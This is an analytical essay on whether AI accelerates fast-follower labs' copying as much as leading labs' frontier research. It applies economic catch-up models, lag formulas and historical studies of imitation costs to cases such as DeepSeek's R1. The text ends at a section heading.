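# Does AI Speed Up Copying as Much as Frontier Research? The Evidence on Fast Followers and Leading AI Labs

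## The claim that followers speed up too

A handful of companies build the large AI models that write text and software, reason through problems and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. The leader is the company with the most capable model at a given time. A fast follower is a lab that reaches a capability months after the leader, partly by using what the leader has shown, published or sold. A company can lead at one time and follow at another. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were in front, and the followers included Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. American companies can be followers too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) drew trend lines through a popular index of benchmark scores that month and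 found Google already behind the Chinese labs.

The leading labs now use their models for a growing part of their own research, including work that human researchers and engineers used to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Some people expect this automated AI research to turn a short lead into a lasting one. Others reply that followers can use the same tools, and that those tools may be best at copying.

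Copying takes several forms. Replication means rebuilding a known method or result from papers, hints or observed behaviour. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by trial and reward to work through long chains of reasoning, and about four months later DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's work. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, but Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that its step-by-step answers could be enough to help train a rival. Reverse engineering means examining a product to work out how it was made. A lab can also hire people who already know the methods it wants to copy.

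Two labs can also reach the same level without either copying the other. Amodei expected American labs to match DeepSeek's low training costs because costs were falling across the whole field, by his guess about fourfold a year, not because anyone would copy DeepSeek. So when a follower reaches the leader's old level, that is, on its own, weak evidence of copying.

### Why a lead might compound

The expectation rests on a feedback loop. A better model does more research per day, so the next model comes sooner and is better still. A lab with a weaker model goes through the same loop more slowly and falls further behind each time.

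Amodei wrote that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, there was at least a possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He was describing a world in which China fails to get millions of advanced chips, and he said it was unclear whether that world would last. He also meant a country's lead, and he expected several American companies to have the chips, so we can't infer from his argument whether the best American lab would stay ahead of the fourth best.

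By May 2026 his company was more confident. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that a lab with more compute (computing capacity) can run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements, which let it get more out of the same chips. It expects this feedback loop to speed up as models take over the research, turning the advantage in compute into a durable lead in AI. The paper puts the American lead at "at least several months" and says tighter policy might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

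Anthropic also argues that the loop doesn't need a machine with good scientific judgement. Even if Claude never becomes good at choosing which problems matter, the company says, its staff would spend their time setting directions while Claude did the rest. Each of them would then steer far more work than before, and the acceleration would still compound.

All of this describes what happens inside the leading lab. The gap widens only if the follower's loop runs more slowly and the follower learns too little from the leader to make up the difference. The dispute is over the second condition.

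### Whitfill's objection

Parker Whitfill posed a puzzle about how a follower could overtake a leading lab. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8 (the numbers stand for any run of successive models). A follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead, having spent far less on research because OpenAI paid for GPT-7 and GPT-8. Whitfill wondered whether people were assuming that OpenAI could ban GPT-8 from helping competitors and asked whether anyone had argued that this was legally or technically possible.

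Some answered that labs would keep their best models for internal use and release weaker general models, narrow tools or finished products made with AI. Others answered that a lab could limit how much outsiders use a model, which would hurt followers if automated research takes a lot of compute.

Labs already withhold models. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, from 24 February 2026, and selected partners got it on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates almost level with it, launched on 9 June. Anthropic could therefore use Mythos Preview for research about fifteen weeks before ordinary customers could use a model almost as strong, though scaling01 cautions that the February version may not have been the final one. That is a useful head start when the whole lead is a matter of months. But the delay was temporary, and a lab that never sold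 anything close to its best model would give up revenue that pays for its chips.

Whitfill's conclusion goes further than his example supports. The example is a good argument that followers can stay close cheaply, but a much weaker one that they overtake. OpenAI has GPT-8 before anyone else and can start on GPT-9 that day. To take the lead, a follower would have to start later, with the same tool, and finish first. Buying access to GPT-8 clearly saves the follower money, but the follower would still have to pay for the computing needed to build GPT-9. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

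Anthropic accepts most of the mechanism. It says Chinese labs have stayed close by using smuggled chips and data centres rented abroad, and by gaining illicit access to American models, which they distil and also use "as tools to accelerate their own AI R&D". Whitfill makes the same point about R&D. The two disagree mainly about whether anyone can stop a leader's models from speeding up its followers. Anthropic thinks stricter chip controls and action against distillation could. It has a commercial interest in both, since it sells the models in question. Its proposals are also aimed at China, and would leave a second-tier American lab about as free to learn from the leader as it is now.

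### Copying is easier, but that is a different claim

The people who run the leading labs broadly agree that following is easier than leading. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in December 2024 that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works, and extremely hard to do something new and risky when you don't know whether it will work. In a later interview, he discussed why several companies' coding models had become useful at about the same time. He thought there were many causes, including stronger models and more feedback from users, but added that things are much easier to do once people know they are possible.

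In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, credited Chinese labs with the engineering skill to catch up. But Dataconomy quoted him as saying that to invent something is "about 100 times harder than it is to copy it", and that he had not yet seen evidence of such invention from China. The 100 is a figure of speech, not a measurement. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), which covered the same interview, reported that he attributed the lack of breakthroughs more to mindset than to talent or hardware.

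Amodei thought that copying was cheap only for a while. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, V3, and adding the reasoning stage to make R1 was probably very cheap, because every lab was then spending so little on that stage that an extra million dollars bought large gains. He predicted that several companies would be able to build good reasoning models only briefly, until spending rose. That hasn't happened so far. Eighteen months later, scaling01 still put Kimi K3 only about five months behind the American frontier on a broad index of capability. Anthropic would answer that distillation and evasion of chip controls kept followers close, and the public evidence doesn't settle how much they contributed.

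These statements are about how hard copying is, and none of them is direct evidence of how much AI helps with it. Taken literally, Hassabis's figure means that an invention takes 100 units of effort and its copy takes 1. If AI cuts both by a factor of ten, they take 10 and 0.1, and the ratio is still 100. The follower's relative advantage grows only if AI cuts the effort of copying by a larger factor than the effort of inventing, and AI could help less with copying even if copying is far easier.

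### What "as much as" leaves open

Whether followers speed up as much as leaders depends partly on what we measure. Suppose the leader scores 160 on a capability scale and gains one point a month, while the follower scores 155.

- The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Here it is five months.
- The capability gap is the difference between them today, which is five points.
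- The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present 160. It is five months if the follower also gains a point a month, and ten months if it gains half a point. The leader will have moved on by then, so a follower can catch up in this sense and still be behind.

If automation doubles both labs' pace, each gains two points a month and the capability gap stays at five points. But the leader now covers five points in two and a half months. Once it has kept the new pace for that long, the calendar lag has halved, even though the follower has not gained on the leader in capability. If the lag had stayed at five months, the gap would have grown to ten points.

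Something like this has already happened. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. At the old pace, a five-month lag meant that the leader's model could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the follower's could. At the new pace, the same lag means tasks about 2.4 times as long. So if the lag in months stays the same while progress speeds up, the gap in what the models can do widens.

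Catch-up time is the hardest of these measures to pin down because it depends on a forecast of the follower's progress and on the date you count from. scaling01 gives Kimi K3 a calendar lag of about five months and a "forward-looking gap" of almost nine. The longer figure runs from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the day in December when Moonshot's trend line reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement in July, the same projection gives a little over five months, so catching up looks much slower than the lag suggests mainly because of the earlier start date.

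Followers may not have equally good AI to work with. The leader has its newest model first and may never sell the full version. But followers also build their own research tools, which can be strong at tasks that matter for AI research. scaling01 places Kimi K3 level with Fable 5 at the frontier on KernelBench, a test of writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run fast, and those programs speed up the experiments behind every new model. Even with an equally good model, a lab with a tenth of the chips can run far fewer copies of the same automated researcher and has less compute left for the experiments those copies propose.

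Copying may be easier to automate than discovery. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. In one recurring test, the company gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The test has a checkable target, meaning a result or score that a program can test automatically. Much of a follower's work has one too, because the leader has already shown which goal is worth pursuing. scaling01 gives this as one possible reason why Chinese labs have lately improved faster than American ones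 on some indices, alongside distillation and luck.

Two things count against the idea that a follower's work is easier to automate than the leader's. First, a follower often sees only how well the leader's model scores, not how it was made, so part of what looks like copying is research, though the follower knows a solution exists. Second, Anthropic argues that the frontier itself advances mostly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the Transformer (the design underneath today's language models) arrive years apart. If that is right, most of the leader's work is as open to automation as the follower's. The important question is then whether automation raises the copying rate (the share of the capability gap that a follower closes each month by learning from the leader) by more or less than it raises the leader's own pace.

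## What economic models predict

Economists usually model a follower as making progress through its own research while also closing a fraction of its gap with the leader. That fraction is the copying rate, δ (delta). With a little algebra, we can work out how a lead changes depending on whether AI raises δ as much as it raises the pace of research.

### Farmers, countries and copying

The copying half of the idea dates to 1966, when Nelson and Phelps published *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They wanted to explain how education makes an economy grow. American farmers with more schooling tended to take up productive new methods earlier. Nelson and Phelps thought this was because educated farmers could better tell promising methods from unpromising ones, while less educated farmers were wise to wait until their friends had tried a method.

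They turned this into two small models. In the first, everyday practice lags the best available knowledge by some number of years, and education shortens the lag. In the second, practice improves each year by a fixed share of the gap between what is known and what people do, and education raises that share. They found the second model somewhat more realistic, since people should adopt new methods faster when there is more to gain from them.

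In the gap version, practice improves in the long run exactly as fast as knowledge does, however educated people are. Education only determines how far practice lags behind. If knowledge grows by 2% a year and people close 10% of the gap each year, the gap settles at 20% of the level of practice. Doubling the growth rate of knowledge doubles that gap unless people also learn to close it twice as fast. The question about fast followers is very close to this one, with AI tools in place of schooling.

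In both models all new knowledge arrives from outside, and the follower discovers nothing. Economists later added a term for the follower's own research.

In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1997) model leading economies whose discoveries set the long-run growth rate, and followers that catch up because copying is cheaper than inventing "over some range". Copying costs tend to rise, though, which slows the followers down. One reason is that followers copy the easiest ideas first, leaving fewer and harder ones to copy. Past some point, inventing may be cheaper.

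### The gap and the lag

Suppose the leader gains v points a month on some scale of capability. The follower gains u points a month from its own research, plus δ times the gap from copying. Each month the gap therefore widens by v and narrows by u + δ × gap. It stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

gap = (v − u) / δ

The leader covers v points a month, so the calendar lag is the gap divided by v:

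lag = (1 − u/v) / δ

Suppose the leader gains v = 1 point a month, the follower gains u = 0.4 points a month from its own work, and copying closes a fraction δ = 0.1 of the gap each month. The gap then settles at (1 − 0.4) / 0.1 = 6 points, which is a lag of 6 months. At that gap, copying adds 0.6 points a month, so the follower matches the leader's pace. Copying adds more when the gap is wider and less when it is narrower, so the gap moves back toward 6 points if it changes.

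Now suppose AI makes some of these activities three times faster and leaves others alone. Once everything has settled down, the results are these:

| What becomes three times faster | v | u | δ | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
| Everything | 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 6 | 2 |
| Both labs' research, but not copying | 3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 18 | 6 |
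| The leader's research and copying, but not the follower's research | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| Only the leader's research | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 26 | 8.7 |

In every row the follower ends up gaining as many points a month as the leader, but how far behind it stays differs. Even when only the leader's research speeds up, the gap widens until copying a tenth of it each month, 2.6 points, makes up for the follower's slower research. Followers will therefore speed up too whatever AI does to copying, so a follower moving as fast as the leader is very little evidence about whether AI speeds up copying.

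Copying affects the lag more than the follower's own research does. Tripling δ cuts the lag by two-thirds, whereas leaving the follower's research at its old speed lengthens it by less than half. Since u/v can't be less than zero, the lag can never exceed 1/δ, which is ten months here, even if the leader becomes a hundred times faster. The capability gap has no such limit, so people who expect a lead to grow indefinitely and people who expect followers to stay within a year can both be right, if the first group means the gap and the second means the lag.

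The ceiling depends on the generous assumption that a follower copies a tenth of the gap every month, however wide the gap becomes. The formula does not include any limit from the follower's chips or staff. A lab 260 points behind would have to copy 26 points a month, and it might not have enough compute.

Under this formula, copying alone also can't get a follower past the leader, because there is less to copy as the gap shrinks and nothing once it closes. To catch up and stay level, the follower needs its own research to run at least as fast as the leader's (u ≥ v). Whitfill's follower would still have to meet this condition after buying GPT-8.

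### What a constant lag means

If the follower's research stays in the same proportion to the leader's, the lag depends only on δ. So if a field accelerates and the lag in months stays the same, copying has not sped up. Anthropic reports that task lengths now double about every four months instead of every seven. If copying and the followers' research had sped up by the same factor, a seven-month lag would now be shrinking toward four months.

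One complication is that the follower's research may not have sped up in proportion to the leader's. If the leader's research speed triples, the follower's stays the same, and the lag remains six months, then the copying rate δ must have risen from 0.1 to about 0.144. Copying would have sped up, but by much less than frontier research.

The other complication is that the lag takes time to settle and can mislead in the meantime. Suppose the pace of both labs' research triples overnight and copying stays the same. After about three months, the gap has grown from six points to nine. The leader now moves at three points a month, so the lag is three months, half what it was, even though copying hasn't improved. The lag then climbs back towards six months over the next two years or so. If both labs' pace instead keeps doubling every year, the lag settles at a little over four months and stays there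 as long as δ doesn't change. A lag that falls for a few months after a burst of progress is therefore poor evidence of faster copying, while a lag that doesn't fall at all is fairly good evidence that copying has not kept up.

### The time it takes to train a model

So far the follower has turned what it learns into capability at once. In practice it often has to train a model first, and a large training run takes months. Suppose this takes m months whatever the follower does. The follower is then always copying what the leader had m months ago, and as long as its own research is slower than the leader's,

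lag = m + (1 − u/v) / δ

With m = 2, the starting lag is eight months. Making everything except training three times faster halves the lag to four months. Even if copying were instant, the lag would still be two months. This fixed delay is the simpler of Nelson and Phelps's two models, and they suggested combining the two.

Because the minimum lag stays the same in months, it puts the leader further ahead in capability as progress speeds up. A leader that first uses a model privately, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, lengthens the lag, at least if we count it from the day the leader had the model.

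But m isn't really fixed. Faster training code shortens a run, and AI is already good at improving code that a program can time and check. Some copying also needs no long run, as with the reasoning stage that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1. The floor is highest for capabilities that come from training a much larger model from scratch, where the number of chips determines how long the run takes.

### A follower chasing a paused leader

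The most detailed application of these ideas to AI is Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on whether rival countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of the scale in the last three months.

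The follower's progress each month is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The copying term drops to zero if the follower gets ahead. The own-research term starts low and grows for two reasons. First, Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. Second, better AI makes research more productive, by a factor of ten as capability rises from 0 to 1.

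Nobody has measured the follower's starting speed or δ, so Gan estimates them from two judgements in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first is that the follower is six months behind, and the second is that it would need about twelve months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Both judgements hold if δ is about 0.106 a month and the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from copying.

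Two durations are enough because copying fades when the leader stops. In the earlier example the follower reaches the leader's present level in six months if the leader keeps moving, since there is always something new to copy. If the leader halts, the stock of uncopied progress runs down, and the follower finishes the journey mostly at its own speed of 0.4 points a month. The time it needs is

catch-up time = ln(1 + δ × gap / u) / δ

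which comes to about 9.2 months. A lab that did all its own research at a steady pace would need six months either way. So the more the catch-up time exceeds the lag, the more the follower must depend on copying.

The 81% is therefore only as reliable as the two judgements behind it. Assuming constant research speeds, Gan calculates that a twelve-month catch-up time implies a copying share of 94% if the follower is four months behind, 80% if six months behind and 58% if eight. Gan presents the inputs as a scenario and describes the copying share as implied by the model, not directly measured.

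A follower that depends less on copying can catch a paused leader sooner. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind with the leader's research capacity and no copying catches up in 4.4 months, compared with twelve for the standard follower. This matters for a second-tier American lab, which may have a lot of compute and little need to distil anyone's model. At equal capability, the standard follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which is what it would get from about 1.7% of the leader's compute. That is very little for a lab only six months behind. If real followers' research compute is a much larger fraction of the leader's, the twelve-month estimate is probably too long, and 81% overstates how much they owe to copying.

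Gan also calculates that the weak follower couldn't pass the leader by copying alone. The leader could cut the share of its compute spent on capability research from 50% to about 0.9% and still keep a very small lead.

### The assumption about copying

In Gan's equation, better AI makes research ten times as productive on both sides, while the copying parameter δ stays at 0.106. This is the row of the table in which both labs' research speeds up and copying doesn't. Gan is studying how long a pause can last, so a constant δ is a reasonable simplification. But the equation can't show whether AI speeds up copying as much as research, because it assumes that copying doesn't speed up.

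The assumption greatly affects the result. With Gan's numbers and neither side pausing, the equation puts the follower at about 0.35 when the leader reaches 1. By then the gap has grown about elevenfold, from 0.06 to 0.65, while the lag has shrunk only from six months to about five. If δ instead rises in step with the productivity of the follower's own AI, and nothing else changes, the follower is at about 0.57 when the leader reaches 1, and the lag is a little over two months.

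Gan's sensitivity runs change the level of δ, but none of them lets it rise as AI gets better. One halves δ, which lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Others lower the copying share and raise the follower's own research to compensate, and at a 41% share the follower catches up in 7.6 months. Another stretches the leader's 18 months to 36 and refits everything, which gives a δ of 0.112. Gan also acknowledges that the diffusion parameters are not causal estimates and that what leaders publish affects how fast others learn.

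A more useful model would make δ depend on the follower's AI, but building it requires evidence from outside the equation on how much AI helps with copying.

### Whether cheap copying discourages invention

These formulas all take the leader's speed as given. But a leading lab chooses how much to spend on research, and it spends because it expects to earn the money back. If copying becomes fast enough, the lab may no longer expect to. Barro and Sala-i-Martin concluded that where intellectual property rights are poorly defined, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy.

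In the table, when everything runs three times faster, the leader has each new capability to itself for two months instead of six. It is still six points ahead at any moment and reaches new capabilities three times as often. If customers pay for being six points better, its monthly income needn't fall. But it now has to pay for three times as much progress a month, so the same lead becomes more expensive to hold unless automation cuts the cost of each step by about two-thirds. Automation might cut the cost of researchers' time per step by that much, but it is less obvious that it would do the same for chips.

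Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider what would happen if AI made it easier to reverse-engineer leading products. Existing research has found that tougher competition leads firms that are neck and neck at the frontier to innovate more, in order to escape it, while firms further behind may give up trying to catch up. Aghion and colleagues expect easier imitation to encourage invention where there was little imitation before, and to discourage it where the threat of imitation becomes too great or too immediate. They also expect some firms to respond by opening new product lines that nobody is copying yet.

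Frontier AI could fall on either side of this. Followers are only months behind, so the threat of imitation is already severe. But Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals, and neither can slow down without giving the other the lead. For now the rivalry seems to be the stronger force, though we can't tell from the model at what δ that would change.

In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues show how very capable AI could bring growth to a halt. In their model, a new general-purpose technology appears, and then people do the research that turns it into a product. The product's inventor earns monopoly profits until the next product displaces it. AI makes new technologies arrive faster, so those profits last for less time. As the time between technologies falls towards zero, so does the return on that research. People stop doing it, and growth tapers off.

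The appendix is about rivals replacing a product with a better one, rather than copying it. Copying has a similar effect on the inventor's income but doesn't move the frontier forward, so if anything it is a clearer case of the problem.

Aghion and colleagues add two caveats to this result. If AI can do the second stage as well, nobody needs to be paid to do it, and growth can become explosive instead. And if speeding up the first stage costs money, firms will stop paying for it once the human research that makes it profitable disappears, so the process stops before reaching the extreme. The caveat about the second stage matters most for AI labs. Anthropic already expects its staff to be left mainly with setting directions, and the appendix result applies only while some such step is both essential and done by humans.

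Cheap copying might change what leaders work on before it changes how much they do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between combining closely related ideas, which is easy but brings small gains, and combining distant ones, which is risky but brings large gains. AI makes the distant combinations easier to find, but it also helps every competitor, so a radical success earns a shorter monopoly. Under some conditions, as AI takes over more research tasks, firms first become more ambitious and then, past a threshold, turn to incremental work. Growth may still rise because the small steps come more often. In this model, as in the appendix, the threat is displacement by the next innovator.

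### What leaders could do about it

A leader worried about copying can lengthen the delay m by holding back its best models. It can lower δ by hiding a model's reasoning, limiting how much customers can use it and publishing less. Aghion and colleagues expected inventors across the economy to respond similarly, replacing patents with trade secrets because an imitator's AI could follow a patent as instructions. Export controls on chips lower u, the follower's own research speed, and probably slow its copying too.

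These measures may delay followers less than leaders hope. For a follower six months behind that needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, Gan finds that a 10% cut in its copying rate, δ, and a 10% cut in its own research each add only about 0.6 months. Halving δ adds only about three. These estimates start from today's gap, however. In the long-run formula, the gap keeps widening after δ falls, and halving δ eventually doubles the lag, from six months to twelve in the worked example. Half of that increase takes more than a year.

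A lab that keeps its work secret loses sales and may also lose access to other people's ideas. In Gan's equation, the leader learns nothing from the follower. This is too simple, because frontier labs can read what DeepSeek and others publish. Aghion and colleagues expect firms in industries that rely heavily on knowledge to gain more by learning from others than they lose when competitors take their business. They adapt this argument from the economist Salomé Baslandze's work on information technology. AI research may well be such an industry.

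Automated copying might widen some gaps. Aghion and colleagues imagined machines that could work out "in no time" how to imitate the newest technology, and worried that poorer countries wouldn't be able to afford them. Researchers in those countries would then spend more and more of their time learning what rich countries' machines had already learned, while rich countries concentrated on inventing. Their argument was about countries, but a lab could be in the same position if it had access to an excellent automated copier and too little compute to run it enough.

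The discouragement argument is weaker for AI than for most industries because a leading lab not only sells its models but also uses them to build the next ones, and a rival who copies a model doesn't take that use away. A lab that believes in this feedback loop has reason to keep investing even if followers shorten each product's life to a few weeks. It still needs revenue or investors to pay for the chips. If that money ran out, the followers would slow down too, because in the long run a lab that relies on copying advances only as fast as the lab it copies.

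## What copying cost before AI

Economists have compared the cost of copying with the cost of inventing in older industries. In those industries, human engineers copied the work of other human engineers, so the figures provide a baseline for judging what AI changes.

### Forty-eight products and their copies

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first such study in 1981. They chose major firms in the north-eastern United States, more or less at random, from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, and then picked 48 products those firms had recently introduced. For each product, they compared what the innovator spent with what a legal copy cost. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, defined the cost of imitation to include research, prototypes, factory equipment, the start of manufacturing and marketing, and inventing around any patent. He measured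 imitation time from the start of the copier's research until its product went on sale.

In Mansfield's figures, copying cost on average about 65% as much as inventing and took about 70% as long. Inventing was therefore about one and a half times as expensive as copying, far less than Hassabis's 100 times. Much of the difference is probably because Mansfield's figures include the costs of a factory and a sales campaign, which a copier has to pay just as the inventor did.

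Copying costs varied a lot between products. Mansfield reported in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that for about half of them, the copy cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. About one copy in seven cost at least as much as the original, even though it wasn't a better product. In many of these cases, the innovator had built up know-how by developing and making related products. Its patents didn't include this know-how, and rivals couldn't easily get it.

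A copy already existed for 34 of the 48 products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on estimates from the innovating firms, which may not know what a rival would have to spend. The study also seems to compare the cost of each successful product with the cost of copying it. If a firm abandons several projects for every one that works, a copier avoids the cost of the abandoned projects, and 65% overstates the relative cost of copying.

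### When rivals find out

The time it takes to copy a product can differ from the calendar lag between the original and the copy, because a copier can start before the original goes on sale or long afterwards. In Mansfield's 1985 study of 100 American firms, rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

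Suppose a product takes three years to develop and a copy takes 70% as long. A rival that hears of the project after 18 months and starts at once will finish about seven months after the original's launch. A rival that starts a year after the launch, once it understands the finished product, will be about three years behind. If AI made everyone's development work three times faster, but the slower rival still had to wait a year for information, its lag would fall only to about 1.7 years, because faster engineering doesn't shorten that wait, which acts like the fixed delay m.

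Firms may also know about an idea for years before they build on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace the spread of ideas and found that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

The broadest evidence on copying comes from a survey of 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of business, reported in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987). The managers described what was typical in their industry, partly so that nobody had to reveal their own firm's practices. One question was how much it would cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation, as a percentage of the original research and development (R&D) cost. The table counts industries by their median answer.

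| Kind of innovation | 50% or less | 51–75% | 76–100% | Over 100%, or no timely copy possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical new product, no patent | 67 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Major new product, no patent | 18 | 58 | 40 | 11 |
| Major new process, no patent | 15 | 55 | 49 | 8 |
| Major new product, patented | 5 | 17 | 63 | 42 |

Of the kinds of innovation in the survey, a training method that a lab keeps secret is most like a major new process with no patent. Respondents in most industries thought copying such a process would cost more than half as much as the original, and those in 84 of 129 industries thought it would take one to three years. Copying was usually cheaper than inventing, but for every kind of innovation, respondents in at most nine industries put the cost of a copy below a quarter of the original.

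These are opinions, and managers within the same industry often disagreed about costs. The sample also left out firms without publicly traded securities, so it probably missed many start-ups. Still, the survey's results are similar to those of Mansfield's product-by-product study. Both found, for example, that patents made drugs much more expensive to copy and electronics only slightly more expensive.

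Managers generally rated a head start and the experience gained from production as better protection than patents, for both products and processes. They thought secrecy worked better for processes than for products, because a firm has to put its product in customers' hands. An AI lab sells access to its product while hiding the process that made it, so its methods might be harder to copy than a machine that a rival can take apart. Levin and colleagues also found little relationship between an industry's copying costs and how well a head start protected its firms. They suggested that being first can be profitable even when duplication is quick and cheap.

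### Why a copier has to do research

Levin and colleagues asked managers to rate the ways firms learn about a rival's technology. Licensing, reverse engineering and hiring the rival's staff all scored reasonably well, but independent research had the highest average rating. One manager said that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's research on other things.

In the theory in *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989), firms do research partly to invent things and partly to learn from others. If a firm needs research to learn, being able to learn easily from rivals may lead it to spend more on research. Economists had usually expected easy learning to make all rivals spend less.

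In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave this ability its name, defining it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. They found that firms' research spending responded to the conditions for learning in their industry, although they acknowledged that part of their analysis did not test the model directly.

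The formula for the lag treats the follower's own research (u) and its copying rate (δ) as separate quantities, but if Cohen and Levinthal are right, a lab that cuts its own research also becomes worse at copying. Gan's standard follower, which does little research of its own but copies very effectively, then looks less plausible. By the same theory, if AI speeds up a follower's own research, it should also raise δ.

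AI could plausibly give a lab some of the absorptive capacity it would otherwise have to build through its own research. A language model has learned from a huge number of published papers, and it can explain an unfamiliar method, write the code for it and test it at small scale. A lab without a specialist in some technique can pay for a fairly good substitute by the hour.

But some of Mansfield's copies were so expensive because the innovator hadn't published the know-how behind the product, and a model can't have learned that know-how from public papers either. A lab also has to recognize which outside ideas are worth taking up, and Anthropic says Claude is still weak at choosing goals. AI doesn't supply the chips for experiments either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), still use much more compute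 on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply get the answers from the leaders.

### Nearly reproducing AlphaFold 2

AI researchers were copying each other's systems before AI could do much of the work. One well-known case is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with a system called RoseTTAFold.

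The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew that protein shapes could be predicted very accurately, and they had a rough outline of AlphaFold 2's design. The model compared the sequences of related proteins, used attention (a way for a network to weigh different parts of its input), and had a final component that produced the shape directly and handled its rotations consistently. The academics had to find their own versions of the detailed architecture, the error measures that guided training and DeepMind's other training innovations, because DeepMind didn't publish those until 15 July 2021, the same day that the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

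RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on average on a standard measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, against about 90% for AlphaFold 2, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing to train, but guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient overall. Knowing that a solution existed and having an outline of it was enough to get RoseTTAFold's academic developers most of the way in a few months, but the last ten points depended on details they didn't have.

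### Reasoning models after o1

Reasoning models spread even faster. Epoch AI notes that several labs besides DeepSeek had them within months of o1. It also cites hearsay that Anthropic rebuilt the technique in about two weeks, though OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

OpenAI had spent years on the research. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, a blog post written soon after R1's release, asks why nobody else had added reasoning to a good language model sooner if it is easy to do.

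The best answer in the post comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He thought OpenAI's proof of concept mattered most, because it showed that the approach was extraordinarily effective and led other labs to set up teams to replicate it. He also thought that hints about dead ends had probably leaked through conversations in San Francisco. One dead end was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branching sequences of steps. He expected replication to take a few months once a lab had the idea.

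DeepSeek still had to work out the details of the training method, write the software, try variations on small models and then run the full-scale version. But its 2024 papers show that it was already working on reasoning, which gave it the kind of absorptive capacity Cohen and Levinthal described. Answers to the training problems, such as those in mathematics, could also be checked automatically, so the team could tell whether a variation was working.

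The cost figures for R1 and o1 are guesses. Second Thoughts cites an estimate that R1 cost a few million dollars, possibly as much as $10 million, once V3 existed, and supposes that o1 cost OpenAI hundreds of millions. That would make copying far cheaper than in Mansfield's study, but the o1 figure covers years of exploration and the R1 figure leaves out V3, the model R1 was built on. Early users also mostly found R1 somewhat weaker than o1, and perhaps good at a narrower range of tasks.

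There were also unsubstantiated reports that DeepSeek had obtained o1's hidden reasoning. If they are true, DeepSeek used distillation as well as replication to build R1. Other labs may have made substantial progress on reasoning models before September 2024, so we can't attribute all of the rapid spread to o1.

I am wary of treating either AI case as typical, because people remember them for how quickly the followers succeeded. Mansfield and his colleagues chose their products first and then asked about copies, so their 1981 study also counted the slow and expensive ones. For an AI lab planning to follow a leader, that study probably gives too high an estimate of the cost, and R1 too low an estimate.

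### Which part of the cost AI would cut

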